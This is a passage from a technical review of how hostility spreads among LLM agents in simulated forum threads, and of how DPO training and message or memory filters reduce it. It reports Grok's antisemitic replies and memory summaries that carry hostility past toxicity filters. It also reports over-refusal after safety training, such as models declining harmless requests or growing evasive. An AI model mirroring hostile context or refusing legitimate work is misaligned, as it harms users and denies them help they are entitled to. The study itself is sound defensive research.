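B-DPO beat DPO by 3 to 8 points. On one automated attack, plain DPO reduced Mistral's safe replies from 77.0% before training to 65.3%, while B-DPO raised them to 81.8%.

It is less clear that balance explains these gains. On Qwen2, the new weights alone raised the StrongReject score by 1.3 points over DPO, while the scaling factor alone, which was meant only to keep training stable, raised it by 2.6. Zhao, Wang and colleagues used only the harmful prompts in XSTest, so they did not measure over-refusal. B-DPO's models may simply refuse more often.

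Balance is also different from the contrast that CHES measures. Two nearly identical refusals would be almost perfectly balanced, but pairs like this caused the collapse in refusals, so balancing the weights doesn't remove the need to choose replies that differ. B-DPO's training data largely avoided such pairs because every harmful request came with one safe and one unsafe reply.

### Does this apply to toxicity?

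These experiments used refusals or general preference data, so applying them to insults is partly guesswork. In the two comparisons described earlier, plain DPO lowered average toxicity on ordinary test prompts in all 11 models. This is reassuring, because toxicity would have risen if the lost probability had gone mainly to insults.

There are also reasons to expect less trouble when training a model to be civil than when training it to refuse. A civil reply and an insult usually differ more than two refusals do. A model can also be civil in many ways, so if one civil reply becomes less likely, another can easily become more likely. By contrast, when a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request, the main alternative is to comply.

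Pairs from the same discussion may be riskier. In the training data that Wang and colleagues built from matched threads, both replies answer the same original post and come from agents with the same neutral instructions. Their filter required a toxicity gap of only 0.1, so a pair with scores of 0.02 and 0.13 would pass even though both replies are civil by the usual cut-off. Such a pair could resemble a pair of refusals, with training favouring one civil reply and making the other less likely.

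A stricter filter would remove these cases. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) generated 25 replies per prompt from a model and 25 from its detoxified version, and required a toxicity gap of more than 0.3. But a large gap does not guarantee that the model represents the two replies differently, because a single word can account for almost all of a sentence's Detoxify score, as in the "stupid essay" example. Word overlap is not a reliable guide to this difference either, since edit distance predicted displacement poorly.

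Developers could measure the similarity directly before training, since calculating CHES takes only one pass through the data. They should also track the probability of civil replies from threads kept out of training, because *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred replies lost probability on held-out test data too.

Over-refusal could be harder to notice, because an agent that declines to discuss immigration whenever a thread becomes heated would still get an excellent toxicity score. To catch this, developers would need to test the agent on angry but legitimate arguments and count how often it gives a useful answer.

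## How does toxic text in the context spread to an agent's later replies?

Before trying any defence, Wang and colleagues measured how hostility spreads through their simulated Reddit threads. One hostile agent made the others much more toxic, even though the others had neutral instructions. The study's figures conflict on how much of this hostility a memory summary can carry by itself.

### Running each thread twice

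Wang and colleagues started each thread with one of 200 real posts. They excluded posts that Detoxify scored above 0.5 so that no thread would start with an openly toxic post. One agent wrote the first reply, and other agents continued the thread.

The researchers ran every thread twice, changing only whether they instructed the first agent to be hostile or constructive. They kept the same post, order of agents, messages visible to each agent and random seed for picking tokens. In both runs, the later agents' instructions described them only as engaged users.

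A consistent difference in the later replies must therefore come from what the first agent wrote. On a real forum, by contrast, a divisive topic could cause both the first insult and the later ones. A single pair of runs can still differ by chance, since the same random seed produces different text once the context differs, so the results are averages over all 200 pairs.

The simplest thread was a chain of four messages, each replying to the one before. The agent whose instructions changed wrote the first message, so the thread had at most three downstream replies.

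### Three measures of spread

If the downstream replies in a run have toxicity scores t₁ to tₙ, their mean is

μ = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n

and the average downstream gap for that thread is

Δμ = μ(toxic run) − μ(neutral run)

Suppose three downstream replies have toxicity scores of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.01 in the toxic run and 0.001 each in the neutral run. The means are 0.32 and 0.001, so the gap is about 0.32, even though only one reply in the toxic run was hostile.

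P95 toxicity describes the worst replies. It is the score *q* for which

share of downstream replies in toxic runs scoring above *q* = 5%

It uses only the toxic runs and subtracts nothing for the neutral ones.

The sub-threshold propagation gap (SPG) is about memory summaries that a toxicity filter would let through. With *c* as the filter's cut-off, usually 0.5,

SPG = mean toxicity of the next reply in toxic runs, where the summary scores below *c* − the same mean in neutral runs

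A positive SPG means that replies after apparently clean summaries were more toxic when the thread had contained a hostile agent.

### Transcripts, summaries and tone

Wang and colleagues describe three ways hostility can persist. The most direct is through the raw transcript. An insult stays there, and every later agent that sees the full history reads it, along with any hostile replies to it.

Memory summaries can carry hostility less visibly. A summary might replace an insult with a remark that the discussion "has become heated". A toxicity filter would pass that remark, but an agent that reads it may still reply more aggressively. Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering. It can happen even when the summary is accurate, because they prompted the model to record the discussion's tone as well as its key points. Prompting for only the key points might pass on less hostility, but they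 did not test this.

The last route, and the only one of the three that DPO can change, is the model's tendency to match the tone of what it reads. The other two routes depend on this tendency, since a model that never matched hostile text would not react to it in a transcript or a summary.

How closely a model matches the tone of its context seems to depend on both the prompt and the training data. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), agents imitating social media users wrote few toxic replies when their prompts contained no example tweets. When the examples were toxic, most models tended to write replies more toxic than the median example. Those agents were meant to imitate someone, so the result may overstate how closely an ordinary agent would match the tone of its context.

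*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) studied models that wrote replies intended to challenge toxic messages. After fine-tuning on examples of such replies, 0.8% of the models' replies were toxic. Further fine-tuning on ordinary Reddit exchanges raised this to 13.3%, and the models began to mirror the style of the message they were answering.

### How far the hostility spread

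The table shows results for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in the four-message chain with no defences. The last-reply column gives the average toxicity of the last reply.

| What later agents read | Average downstream gap | SPG | Last reply | P95 toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.268 | – | 0.143 | 0.935 |
| Only the message they answer | 0.166 | – | 0.017 | 0.897 |
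| That message and a summary | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.931 |
| Only a summary | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.033 | 0.678 |

With the full transcript, downstream replies averaged 0.269 in the toxic runs and 0.001 in the neutral ones. The high P95 suggests that some replies were civil and others very hostile. If a hostile reply typically scores about 0.9, an average of 0.269 would mean roughly three in ten were hostile.

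When each agent read only the message it was answering, the hostility mostly died out by the end of the chain. The last agent did not see the original insult, and the reply it saw was often civil.

Adding a summary barely changed the average gap, but the toxicity of the last reply rose more than eightfold, from 0.017 to 0.147. This is probably the study's best evidence that summaries affect toxicity, because it doesn't depend on SPG. The summary seems to have kept the argument going after the original insult was no longer in the context.

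All of these summaries scored below 0.5, so none would have triggered a standard filter. They averaged 0.085 in the toxic runs and 0.0007 in the neutral runs. The replies that followed them averaged 0.141 and 0.001, which gives the SPG of 0.140.

However, that figure does not measure the effect of the summary alone, because the agents also read the message they were answering. The second agent in the chain therefore read the first agent's insult directly. Only the runs in the last row, where agents read just a summary, isolate the summary's effect.

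### Two measures that disagree

In those summary-only runs, the SPG was 0.097 but the average gap was 0.012. The cut-off did not cause this difference, because it excluded no summaries. SPG might, however, leave out a reply that has no earlier summary to pair with.

Neither possibility can explain a difference this large. An average gap of 0.0115 over three downstream replies means the differences at the three positions add up to about 0.035. Neutral replies score close to zero, so no position can have a difference much below zero to offset a large one elsewhere. The difference at any one position is therefore at most about 0.04, and an average over any of these replies could not reach 0.097.

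The P95 doesn't fit the average gap either. If 5% of replies score above 0.678, those replies alone bring the mean to at least 0.034 (0.05 × 0.678), nearly three times what the gap implies. The gap could be wrong, but the P95 could also be a copying error, because the same table lists an identical P95, to four decimal places, for a different condition. Wang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

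Which figure is right matters for anyone designing an agent's memory. A summary alone carries about 4% as much hostility as a full transcript if the figure is 0.012, but more than a third as much if it is closer to 0.097.

The reported toxicity scores for the summaries are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report that at least 99% of the summaries passed the filter even with the cut-off at 0.03, and that SPG stayed near 0.14 at every cut-off from 0.03 to 0.5. If almost every summary scored below 0.03 and none reached 0.5, the summaries from the toxic runs could not average more than about 0.04, but their reported average is 0.085. A stricter filter might therefore catch more of these summaries than the reported pass rates imply.

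SPG can also be too low. Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with summaries and no defences, and found an average gap of 0.130 but an SPG of only 0.015. They attribute the low SPG to the model's safety training. It may instead be low because some of Llama's summaries repeated the insults, scored above 0.5 and were therefore excluded from the SPG calculation. They don't report what share of Llama's summaries were kept. If many were excluded, SPG would compare the mildest toxic runs with nearly all the neutral ones, and the two groups would no longer be properly matched.

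### Branching threads and repeated insults

Wang and colleagues also varied the shape of the thread and let the first agent post several hostile messages instead of one. Agents in these runs could see all earlier messages.

| Thread shape | Gap after one hostile message | Gap after several |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.268 | Not reported |
| Tree, three replies per message | 0.107 | 0.225 |
| Tree with links between branches | 0.034 | 0.155 |
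| Shallow tree, five replies per message | 0.025 | 0.060 |

Repeated hostility increased the gap by 2.1 to 4.6 times. Branching reduced it, which Wang and colleagues describe as dilution because one hostile message is a smaller share of what agents read in a busy thread.

A smaller average can still mean more toxic text in total, which may matter more to someone running a forum. The three-way tree has 40 messages, so an average gap of 0.107 over 39 downstream replies adds up to about 4.2. In the chain, an average gap of 0.268 over three replies adds up to about 0.8. By this measure, one hostile message had about five times as much effect in the tree, although the estimate for the tree is very uncertain: the 95% confidence interval for its average gap is 0.013 to 0.220.

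They also tested summaries in the tree, the second setting for that test. The summaries averaged 0.016. The SPG was 0.049 and the average gap was 0.039, so the two measures are roughly similar here.

### Evidence from other agent networks

Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, gave 30 agents personality profiles and had them discuss topics such as abortion and climate change. The correlation between the toxicity of a message and that of its reply was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the five most toxic agents talked only with one another and the least toxic agent, the group became more toxic than it had been in the full population, and so did the least toxic agent. Fidone and colleagues used a model without safety training and a prompt that allowed toxic language, so their finding that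 hostility can spread among agents may not apply to typical commercial chatbots.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label personal hostility in Moltbook's first month of posts. The hostile share of comments was 3.6% after an ordinary post and 13.7% after a hostile one. It rose from 11.1% to 25.9% after a hostile first comment. Most hostile comments got no direct reply, and the replies they did get were mostly neutral.

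Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about the same site. Of the replies to negative messages, 53.4% were neutral and only 29.7% were negative. But only 17.4% of replies to neutral messages were negative, so negative replies were still more likely after negative messages. Negative posts also drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, which gives them more chances to influence someone.

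The two studies differ in emphasis but largely agree that hostility or negativity makes similar replies more likely, though most agents don't reply that way. They draw on some of the same data, so they don't independently confirm each other. Ben chaabane and colleagues also measured sentiment, so a gloomy but polite post counts as negative in their study.

*Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) audited about 75,000 agents on Chirper.ai, an older network of AI agents, and found that toxic replies were more likely after toxic posts. About 68% of the agents that wrote toxic replies had no explicit instruction to be toxic. Most of the content came from older models, including GPT-3.5.

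Coppolillo and colleagues also argue that repeated exposure makes agents more toxic over time, but their evidence for this is weaker. They counted the posts each agent had answered and checked whether it had ever written a toxic reply. An agent with a constant 2% chance of being toxic in each reply would have a 64% chance of at least one toxic reply after 50 posts and a 95% chance after 150, even though its behaviour had not changed. Toxic posts had a stronger effect than harmless ones, which the growing number of replies does not explain. But agents choose which posts to answer, so some may seek out toxic posts because they already tend to write toxic replies.

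### Grok's replies on X

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. In xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the posts that Grok was answering played a large part.

According to xAI, an update on 7 July accidentally restored some old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. One read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." xAI concluded that this line made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of answering responsibly or refusing. Two other lines were instructions not to worry about offending people and to keep replies engaging. xAI says it identified these lines through experiments, but its statement doesn't include the results.

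If this account is right, Grok's failure combined two of the routes that Wang and colleagues describe. Hateful posts reached the model through the thread, and its instructions made it more likely to match their tone. Hostility spread among the simulated agents even without such instructions.

The posts Grok was answering were probably not the only cause of its toxic replies. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a change xAI had made a few days earlier to Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Users also asked directly for some of the worst material. A CNN report carried by KION describes several people prompting Grok to write graphic scenes of sexual violence against a real researcher. Those replies are closer to harmful compliance than to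 hostility spreading through a thread.

xAI could remove the faulty instructions within a day. Developers cannot delete a habit of matching tone in the same way if the model learned it from training data such as Reddit arguments.

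## How is DPO trained to stay civil when the conversation is toxic?

Developers can make a model less likely to match hostile text by building DPO pairs in which the rejected reply is toxic. One method instructs the model to write toxic replies and then trains it against them. A newer method collects the toxic replies the model writes in hostile threads and trains it to prefer replies from matched calm threads.

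### Adversarial DPO

*Adversarial DPO* (Kim and Lee, 2024) is based on the idea that a model learns more from toxic replies it could have written itself than from other toxic text. Kim and Lee trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in two stages.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on ordinary assistant dialogues and about 8,000 toxic ones from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset in which crowd workers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Kim and Lee added a special marker, called a control token, to each toxic dialogue. The model learned to write toxic replies when the token was present and ordinary replies otherwise.

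In the second stage, the model answered a separate set of assistant dialogues. It wrote two ordinary replies to each and, with the token added, a toxic one. A larger Llama 2 chat model chose the better of the two ordinary replies. Each dialogue *x* then had a preferred reply y⁺, a rejected reply y⁻ and a toxic reply yᵗ, and the loss was

L = −log σ(β × Δ + γ × Δᵗ)

where Δ is the ordinary DPO margin between y⁺ and y⁻, and

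Δᵗ = [log P(y⁺ | x) − log Pᵗ(y⁺ | x)] − [log P(yᵗ | x) − log Pᵗ(yᵗ | x)]

Pᵗ denotes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model that is given the control token. The second margin therefore has the same form as the first, with the toxic reply as the rejected one and this toxic copy as the reference model. Gamma (γ) sets the strength of this second margin. The best results came with β at 0.3 and γ at 0.2.

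The toxic copy makes training gentler because it assigns a high probability to toxic replies and a low one to civil replies, so Δᵗ is usually above zero before training begins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token raises the toxic reply's log-probability from −44 to −38 and lowers the preferred reply's from −40 to −46. Δᵗ then starts at 12, or 2.4 after multiplying by γ, and the weight in the gradient starts at about 0.08, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. Training therefore has little effect on a dialogue if the model already answers it very differently with and without the token.

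### Less evasive, but slightly more toxic

Kim and Lee tested the models on 772 Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations and on Blended Skill Talk, a set of friendly conversations. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was toxic, evasive or coherent. Two versions of ordinary DPO started from different fine-tuned models.

| Training | Toxic, adversarial chat | Evasive, adversarial chat | Evasive, friendly chat | Coherent, friendly chat |
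|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without toxic dialogues | 4.7% | 35.1% | 9.4% | 91.3% |
| The same, then DPO | 0.1% | 56.0% | 23.7% | 81.5% |
| Fine-tuning with toxic dialogues | 13.3% | 31.7% | 2.2% | 98.5% |
| The same, then DPO | 0.2% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 87.7% |
| The same, then adversarial DPO | 1.2% | 33.9% | 2.7% | 98.0% |

After adversarial DPO, about nine of 772 replies were toxic, compared with one or two after ordinary DPO. But ordinary DPO made the models much more evasive, even in friendly conversations, where there was almost no toxicity to remove. Adversarial DPO hardly changed how the models handled those conversations.

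The method's final toxicity rate was 1.2%, about a quarter of the 4.7% for the model that never trained on toxic dialogues. The drop from 13.3% overstates the benefit, because the method's own first stage had raised the rate to that level. The advantage on evasiveness is somewhat uncertain, because Kim and Lee trained each model only once and GPT-4 agreed with human annotators less on evasiveness than on toxicity or coherence.

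Later work has given the method only modest attention. Liu and colleagues list it among the safety variants of DPO in their survey, but Wang and colleagues do not cite it in their work on hostile threads. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (2025) has a similar name but is a different method that applies adversarial training (training on deliberately difficult inputs) to models that process images as well as text.

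For agents, the main limitation of adversarial DPO is that a token, rather than a hostile conversation, triggers the toxic replies in the training data. The preference stage used conversations with an assistant, few of which probably resemble a quarrel between strangers on a forum. The model learns to avoid toxic replies in general but gets little training in answering insults.

### Pairs from matched threads

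Wang and colleagues used hostile conversations to produce the toxic replies. They paired replies from the same position in matched neutral and toxic threads, treating the neutral thread's reply as preferred and the toxic thread's reply as rejected. Training places both replies after the toxic thread's context. The preferred reply shows what the agent would have written if nobody had been hostile.

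Suppose a post proposes closing a street to cars. In the neutral run, the first agent asks where the traffic figures come from, and the second replies, "The council counted cars for two weeks in May." In the toxic run, the first agent writes that only a fool would trust the figures, and the second replies, "You clearly haven't read them, genius." The training example uses the post and the remark about fools as context, the reply about the council as the preferred response, and the "genius" reply as the rejected one.

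The table gives invented log-probabilities for the two replies.

| Reply | Calm context, before training | Hostile context, before training | Hostile context, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | −30 | −42 | −40 |
| "Genius" | −50 | −33 | −41 |

Before training, the hostile context makes the "genius" reply about 8,100 times as likely as the council reply. After training, the council reply is 2.7 times as likely as the "genius" reply. The margin grows from 0 to 10, which lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.313 when β is 0.1.

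### Why both replies share the hostile context

It might seem more natural to score each reply after the messages that produced it. The margin would then be

[log P(y⁺ | calm) − log P₀(y⁺ | calm)] − [log P(y⁻ | hostile) − log P₀(y⁻ | hostile)]

Wang and colleagues argue that this would not teach the model to resist hostility. Each reply is already plausible in its own context, so the model would only learn to be civil in calm threads, which it already is.

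This is slightly too strong, because training would still make the "genius" reply less likely in the hostile thread. But it would make the council reply more likely only in the calm thread. The loss would not favour a civil reply to the remark about fools, so the probability taken from the "genius" reply could go to a different insult.

DPO's derivation also requires both replies to share one context. The sum over all possible replies, Z(x), is then the same for both and cancels. Two contexts give two different sums, which don't cancel, so the loss no longer follows from a model of how people choose between replies. Wang and colleagues did not train a model with separate contexts, so the practical difference is unknown.

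### The recipe

The training ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through about 4,000 preference pairs three times, with β set to 0.1, and took about six hours on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

Wang and colleagues trained only LoRA's added parameters, called adapters. The adapters have a rank of 16, which limits how complex their changes can be, and contain about 14 million parameters, or 0.17% of the model's total. They modify only the attention parts of each layer. This is a sensible choice because attention carries information from earlier messages into the reply, but the team did not compare it with training other parts.

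The learning rate was 0.000005, a fortieth of the rate that Cherednichenko and Klypa used for their adapters. The lower rate makes severe side effects less likely, but may also have limited the improvement.

### The missing reference model

The loss that Wang and colleagues print has no reference model. In the notation used here, it is

L = −log σ(β × [log P(y⁺ | hostile) − log P(y⁻ | hostile)])

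They report using the TRL software library's DPOTrainer, which normally includes the reference model. The formula is therefore probably a simplification, but a reader who implemented it as printed would train a different model.

The two losses differ more than usual on these pairs because the hostile context makes the rejected reply more likely from the start. In the example, the standard loss starts at 0.693 with a weight of 0.5, while the printed one starts at 1.24 with a weight of 0.71. After training, the weights fall to 0.27 and 0.48. The printed loss therefore has a stronger and longer-lasting effect on training, which would help make the civil reply more likely than the toxic one. However, it no longer measures change from the original model, so it would also do less to preserve the model's other behaviour. A long civil reply would also get extra weight just because longer texts have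 lower probabilities.

### A preferred reply to a different message

In the example, the council reply is civil, but it answers a question that nobody asked in the hostile thread and doesn't follow from the remark about fools. The mismatch probably gets worse later in a thread, because by the fourth message the two runs may be on different topics.

In the matched threads, the same model wrote both replies, but only the rejected one is typical of what it writes in the hostile context. Training could therefore teach the model to be less relevant as well as more civil. Ordinary DPO pairs avoid this risk. *DCRM* (2025) notes that the original DPO method sampled both replies from the reference model in response to the same prompt.

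Training can also make an improbable preferred reply even less probable, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. *Generative Spatiotemporal Intent Sequence Recommendation via Implicit Reasoning in Amap* (2026) deals with similar counterfactual pairs in a system that recommends plans to map users. Its loss includes a term that protects the preferred plan's probability and others that limit how far training can separate the two plans. A similar safeguard might help with hostile threads, although a rejected insult needs less protection than a rejected plan that would suit another user.

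### Where the pairs came from

Wang and colleagues do not explain how they obtained so many pairs. Their filter kept about 68% of the candidates, so they must have started with about 5,900. One four-message chain for each of the 200 posts would give at most 600. The rest must have come from repeated runs, larger threads or additional posts.

They also don't state whether the posts used for training were separate from the 200 used for testing. If the two sets overlapped, the model may have seen test posts, and perhaps similar insults, during training. Its score might then overstate how civil it would be in new threads.

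Many of the rejected replies may be only slightly ruder than the preferred ones. In the Llama test threads without defences, downstream replies were on average only 0.130 more toxic in the toxic runs. If the training candidates came from similar threads and 68% passed the filter, the average gap among the pairs kept could be only about 0.19. The gap could be larger if the pairs came from more hostile threads, or if the 68% excludes pairs in which the toxic run's reply was no more toxic than the neutral one. Publishing the distribution of gaps would show how large they are.

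### Learning to ignore too much

Other researchers have used the same kind of pair for different problems, with mixed results. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired each altered prompt with a preferred reply to the clean version and a rejected reply to the altered one. For sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's wrong answer, they altered the prompt by adding a remark that the user favoured that answer.

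Training on the pairs improved four of the five models tested. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest, went from avoiding sycophancy 48.9% of the time to 72.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 86.0% to 73.0%. Supervised training on the clean prompt's reply alone did better than DPO on every model except the smallest, so the rejected reply may not always be worth including. Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison for toxicity.

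Irpan and colleagues used similar pairs to teach Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse disguised harmful requests. The model became much safer but also refused more harmless requests. On one set of 105 harmless requests written to resemble attacks, it answered 63.8%, down from 98.1% before the training. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce this problem, and warn that models trained this way may learn to ignore too much of the prompt.

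Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested that risk in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. They trained models to answer questions correctly despite misleading hints. One version of DPO used only prompts with misleading hints. The other used the same pairs of replies with equal shares of prompts containing misleading hints, correct hints, irrelevant text and no hint. None of the test questions appeared in the training data. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B.

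| Training | Misleading hint | Correct hint | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.5% |
| DPO on misleading hints only | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.9% |
| DPO on all four kinds of prompt | 63.1% | 80.0% | 72.0% |

Both versions resisted misleading hints about equally well, but the first made the model much worse at using correct hints. This side effect was far smaller on Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy with correct hints fell from 98.1% to 95.4%.

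All the pairs Wang and colleagues describe use hostile contexts, so their model could learn a similar shortcut by paying less attention to other people's messages. It would then match their tone less but also miss their arguments. Adding pairs from calm threads, and from angry threads that contain useful information, would discourage this. Sun and colleagues could reuse one pair everywhere because the correct answer never changed. In a conversation, the best reply depends on what the other person wrote, so each kind of thread may need its own replies.

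### Is it best to ignore an insult?

An agent in a neutral run never sees the insult, so it cannot object to it. The training therefore teaches the model to carry on as if nobody had been hostile. That is often sensible when the insult is a passing remark about someone's judgement, but less so when the message threatens a participant or attacks people for their race.

Kim and Lee give an example in which a user claims the world would be better without Black people. The model trained with ordinary DPO calls the language incorrect and offensive and says it would not respond. The adversarial DPO model calls the opinion racist and says it doesn't want to hear it. The original model, which had neither kind of training, also objects and is the only one to explain why.

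The filter used by Wang and colleagues could teach a model not to object to insults. If an agent in the toxic run wrote "Calling people fools isn't an argument", Detoxify might give the sentence a high toxicity score because it repeats the insult. The sentence would then become the rejected reply, although many moderators would prefer it to a remark about traffic counts.

A better preferred reply could come from the hostile thread itself. Developers could sample several replies to the same insult and choose one that is both civil and relevant. Such replies should not be hard to find. Even with the full transcript, gpt-4o-mini's downstream replies had an average toxicity score of 0.269, so at least 46% of them must have scored below 0.5. The chosen reply would fit the conversation, and the model would be more likely to produce it before training. But a person or another model would have to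 judge the replies, whereas matched threads provide the labels automatically.

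## Does DPO still help once the agent's context is cleaned?

DPO trains a model to stay civil after reading hostile text. Developers can also clean that text before the model reads it, which leaves less toxicity for DPO to prevent. Wang and colleagues tested both defences, separately and together. DPO clearly helped on its own, but once rules had cleaned the stored messages and memory summaries, its further effect on the average gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

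### How the state controls work

A state control is a rule that cleans, rewrites or blocks text before an agent reads or stores it. The controls here all use Detoxify's toxicity score, with a cut-off of 0.5.

A read-side sanitiser checks messages before an agent reads them. It either replaces each toxic message with a placeholder (redaction) or rewrites it to remove the hostile language while keeping the content.

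A write gate makes the same changes to an agent's message before the system stores it. If an agent writes that only a fool would trust the traffic figures, the gate might change this to "I don't trust the traffic figures". Later agents and the model that updates the summary then read the milder version.

Memory controls protect the summary itself. If *M* is the current summary, *v* is the new message and tox is the Detoxify score, the two versions are:

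Memory rewriting: write M′ = Summarise(M, v), then store Rewrite(M′) if tox(M′) > 0.5 and M′ otherwise

Memory gating: keep M if tox(v) > 0.5, and store Summarise(M, v) otherwise

Memory rewriting therefore checks the finished summary, while memory gating checks the message before it enters the summary.

Wang and colleagues report results for the write gate and both memory controls, but none for the read-side sanitiser alone. The sanitiser would matter most for text that no agent in the system wrote, such as web pages or posts by human users, because that text may never pass through the write gate.

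### Cleaning messages before summarising them

A summary can carry hostility and still score below 0.5, so a rule that checks only finished summaries may leave it unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that developers should clean messages before the model summarises them.

They tested this on gpt-4o-mini, in the four-message chain where each agent reads a summary and the message it is answering.

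| Control | Average gap | SPG | Last reply | P95 toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.931 |
| Rewrite finished summaries | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.045 | 0.413 |
| Keep toxic messages out of summaries | 0.041 | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.678 |
| Redact toxic messages before storing them | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.026 | 0.263 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before storing them | 0.007 | 0.0006 | 0.015 | 0.281 |

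Rewriting finished summaries reduced the average gap by 85% but SPG by only 39%. Rewriting the messages first reduced SPG by more than 99%.

The third row complicates this explanation. Memory gating also acts before the model summarises anything, yet it left an SPG of 0.103, higher than rewriting finished summaries did. Unlike memory gating, the write gate also changes the copy of the message that the next agent reads directly. That copy affects SPG too, so the write gate's advantage may come from cleaning the message everywhere and have little to do with timing.

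The figures are also inconsistent in the same way as those from the undefended runs. A gap of 0.024 over three downstream replies adds up to about 0.073, which is too small to produce an SPG of 0.086. With redaction, a P95 of 0.263 means the worst 5% of replies alone add at least 0.013 to the mean, four times the reported gap. The write gate is probably the best control in the table, but the exact size of its lead is doubtful.

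### A rule that should have done nothing

Memory rewriting should have had no effect on gpt-4o-mini, because it changes only summaries that score above 0.5, and every summary in the undefended runs scored below that. It would leave the first summary alone, so the next agent would read the same text as before, and so on to the end of the thread. The defended and undefended runs would be identical if they used the same random seeds, and their averages over 200 threads should still be close if they used different ones.

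Instead, the average toxicity of the summaries fell from 0.085 to 0.012, and the average gap fell by 85%. The code may have rewritten every summary, or used a lower cut-off than the paper states. In either case, a developer who copied the published rule might get no protection.

Another possibility is that these runs left out the message being answered. In the earlier runs where agents read only a summary, the summaries averaged 0.014 and the SPG was 0.097, close to the values for both memory controls. The P95 for memory gating, 0.6775, is identical to that of the summary-only runs. If the agents never saw the insult directly, that would explain much of the improvement. Wang and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

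### Nine combinations on Llama

DPO requires access to a model's parameters, so the main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition covered 200 posts and used the same four-message chain. Later agents read the earlier messages and a running summary. "Transcript control" means rewriting toxic messages before storing them, and "memory control" means rewriting toxic summaries.

The ± figures are standard errors, which estimate how much an average would vary by chance if someone repeated the experiment. P95 has no published standard error.

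| Defence | Last reply | P95 toxicity | Average gap | SPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 ± 0.012 | 0.905 | 0.130 ± 0.015 | 0.0149 ± 0.008 |
| Output filter | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 0.651 | 0.061 ± 0.010 | 0.0143 ± 0.004 |
| DPO | 0.060 ± 0.009 | 0.780 | 0.061 ± 0.012 | 0.0086 ± 0.006 |
| Transcript control | 0.031 ± 0.006 | 0.175 | 0.031 ± 0.007 | 0.0053 ± 0.003 |
| Memory control | 0.080 ± 0.011 | 0.763 | 0.081 ± 0.013 | 0.0027 ± 0.002 |
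| Transcript and memory | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 0.137 | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 0.0012 ± 0.001 |
| Transcript and DPO | 0.015 ± 0.003 | 0.203 | 0.016 ± 0.004 | 0.0036 ± 0.002 |
| Memory and DPO | 0.040 ± 0.007 | 0.495 | 0.041 ± 0.008 | 0.0018 ± 0.001 |
| All three | 0.011 ± 0.002 | 0.103 | 0.006 ± 0.003 | 0.0014 ± 0.001 |

DPO alone more than halved the average gap, even though the agents still read the original insult. It did much less for the worst replies, since P95 fell only from 0.905 to 0.780. A forum that used DPO as its only defence would see fewer hostile replies, but some would still be very hostile.

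Transcript control alone did better than DPO on every measure. It cut the average gap to 0.031 and P95 to 0.175 without training. Adding both DPO and memory control reduced them to 0.006 and 0.103, the lowest values in the table.

The Llama results give little support to the rule about cleaning before summarising. SPG was lower after rewriting finished summaries (0.0027) than after rewriting messages first (0.0053). This reverses the gpt-4o-mini result, but the difference is within the error. Wang and colleagues write that their rule holds for both models, but the Llama result they cite comes from the condition that used both controls, so it can't show which order is better.

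### Does DPO multiply the effect of the other controls?

DPO roughly halved the average gap in every setting. The table shows the ratio of the gap with DPO to the gap without it, calculated from the unrounded figures. The last column is the reduction divided by its standard error, with the two conditions treated as independent. A reduction with a value below about 2 in that column could easily be due to chance.

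| Other defences in place | Gap without DPO | Gap with DPO | Factor | Reduction in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1302 | 0.0605 | 0.46 | 3.6 |
| Memory control | 0.0807 | 0.0407 | 0.50 | 2.6 |
| Transcript control | 0.0309 | 0.0159 | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| Both | 0.0108 | 0.0059 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe the effects of DPO and state controls as roughly multiplicative. In their view, state controls reduce the hostile text that reaches the model, and DPO reduces how strongly the model reacts to what still reaches it. If a state control removed three quarters of the hostile text and DPO halved the reaction to the rest, an eighth of the original gap would remain.

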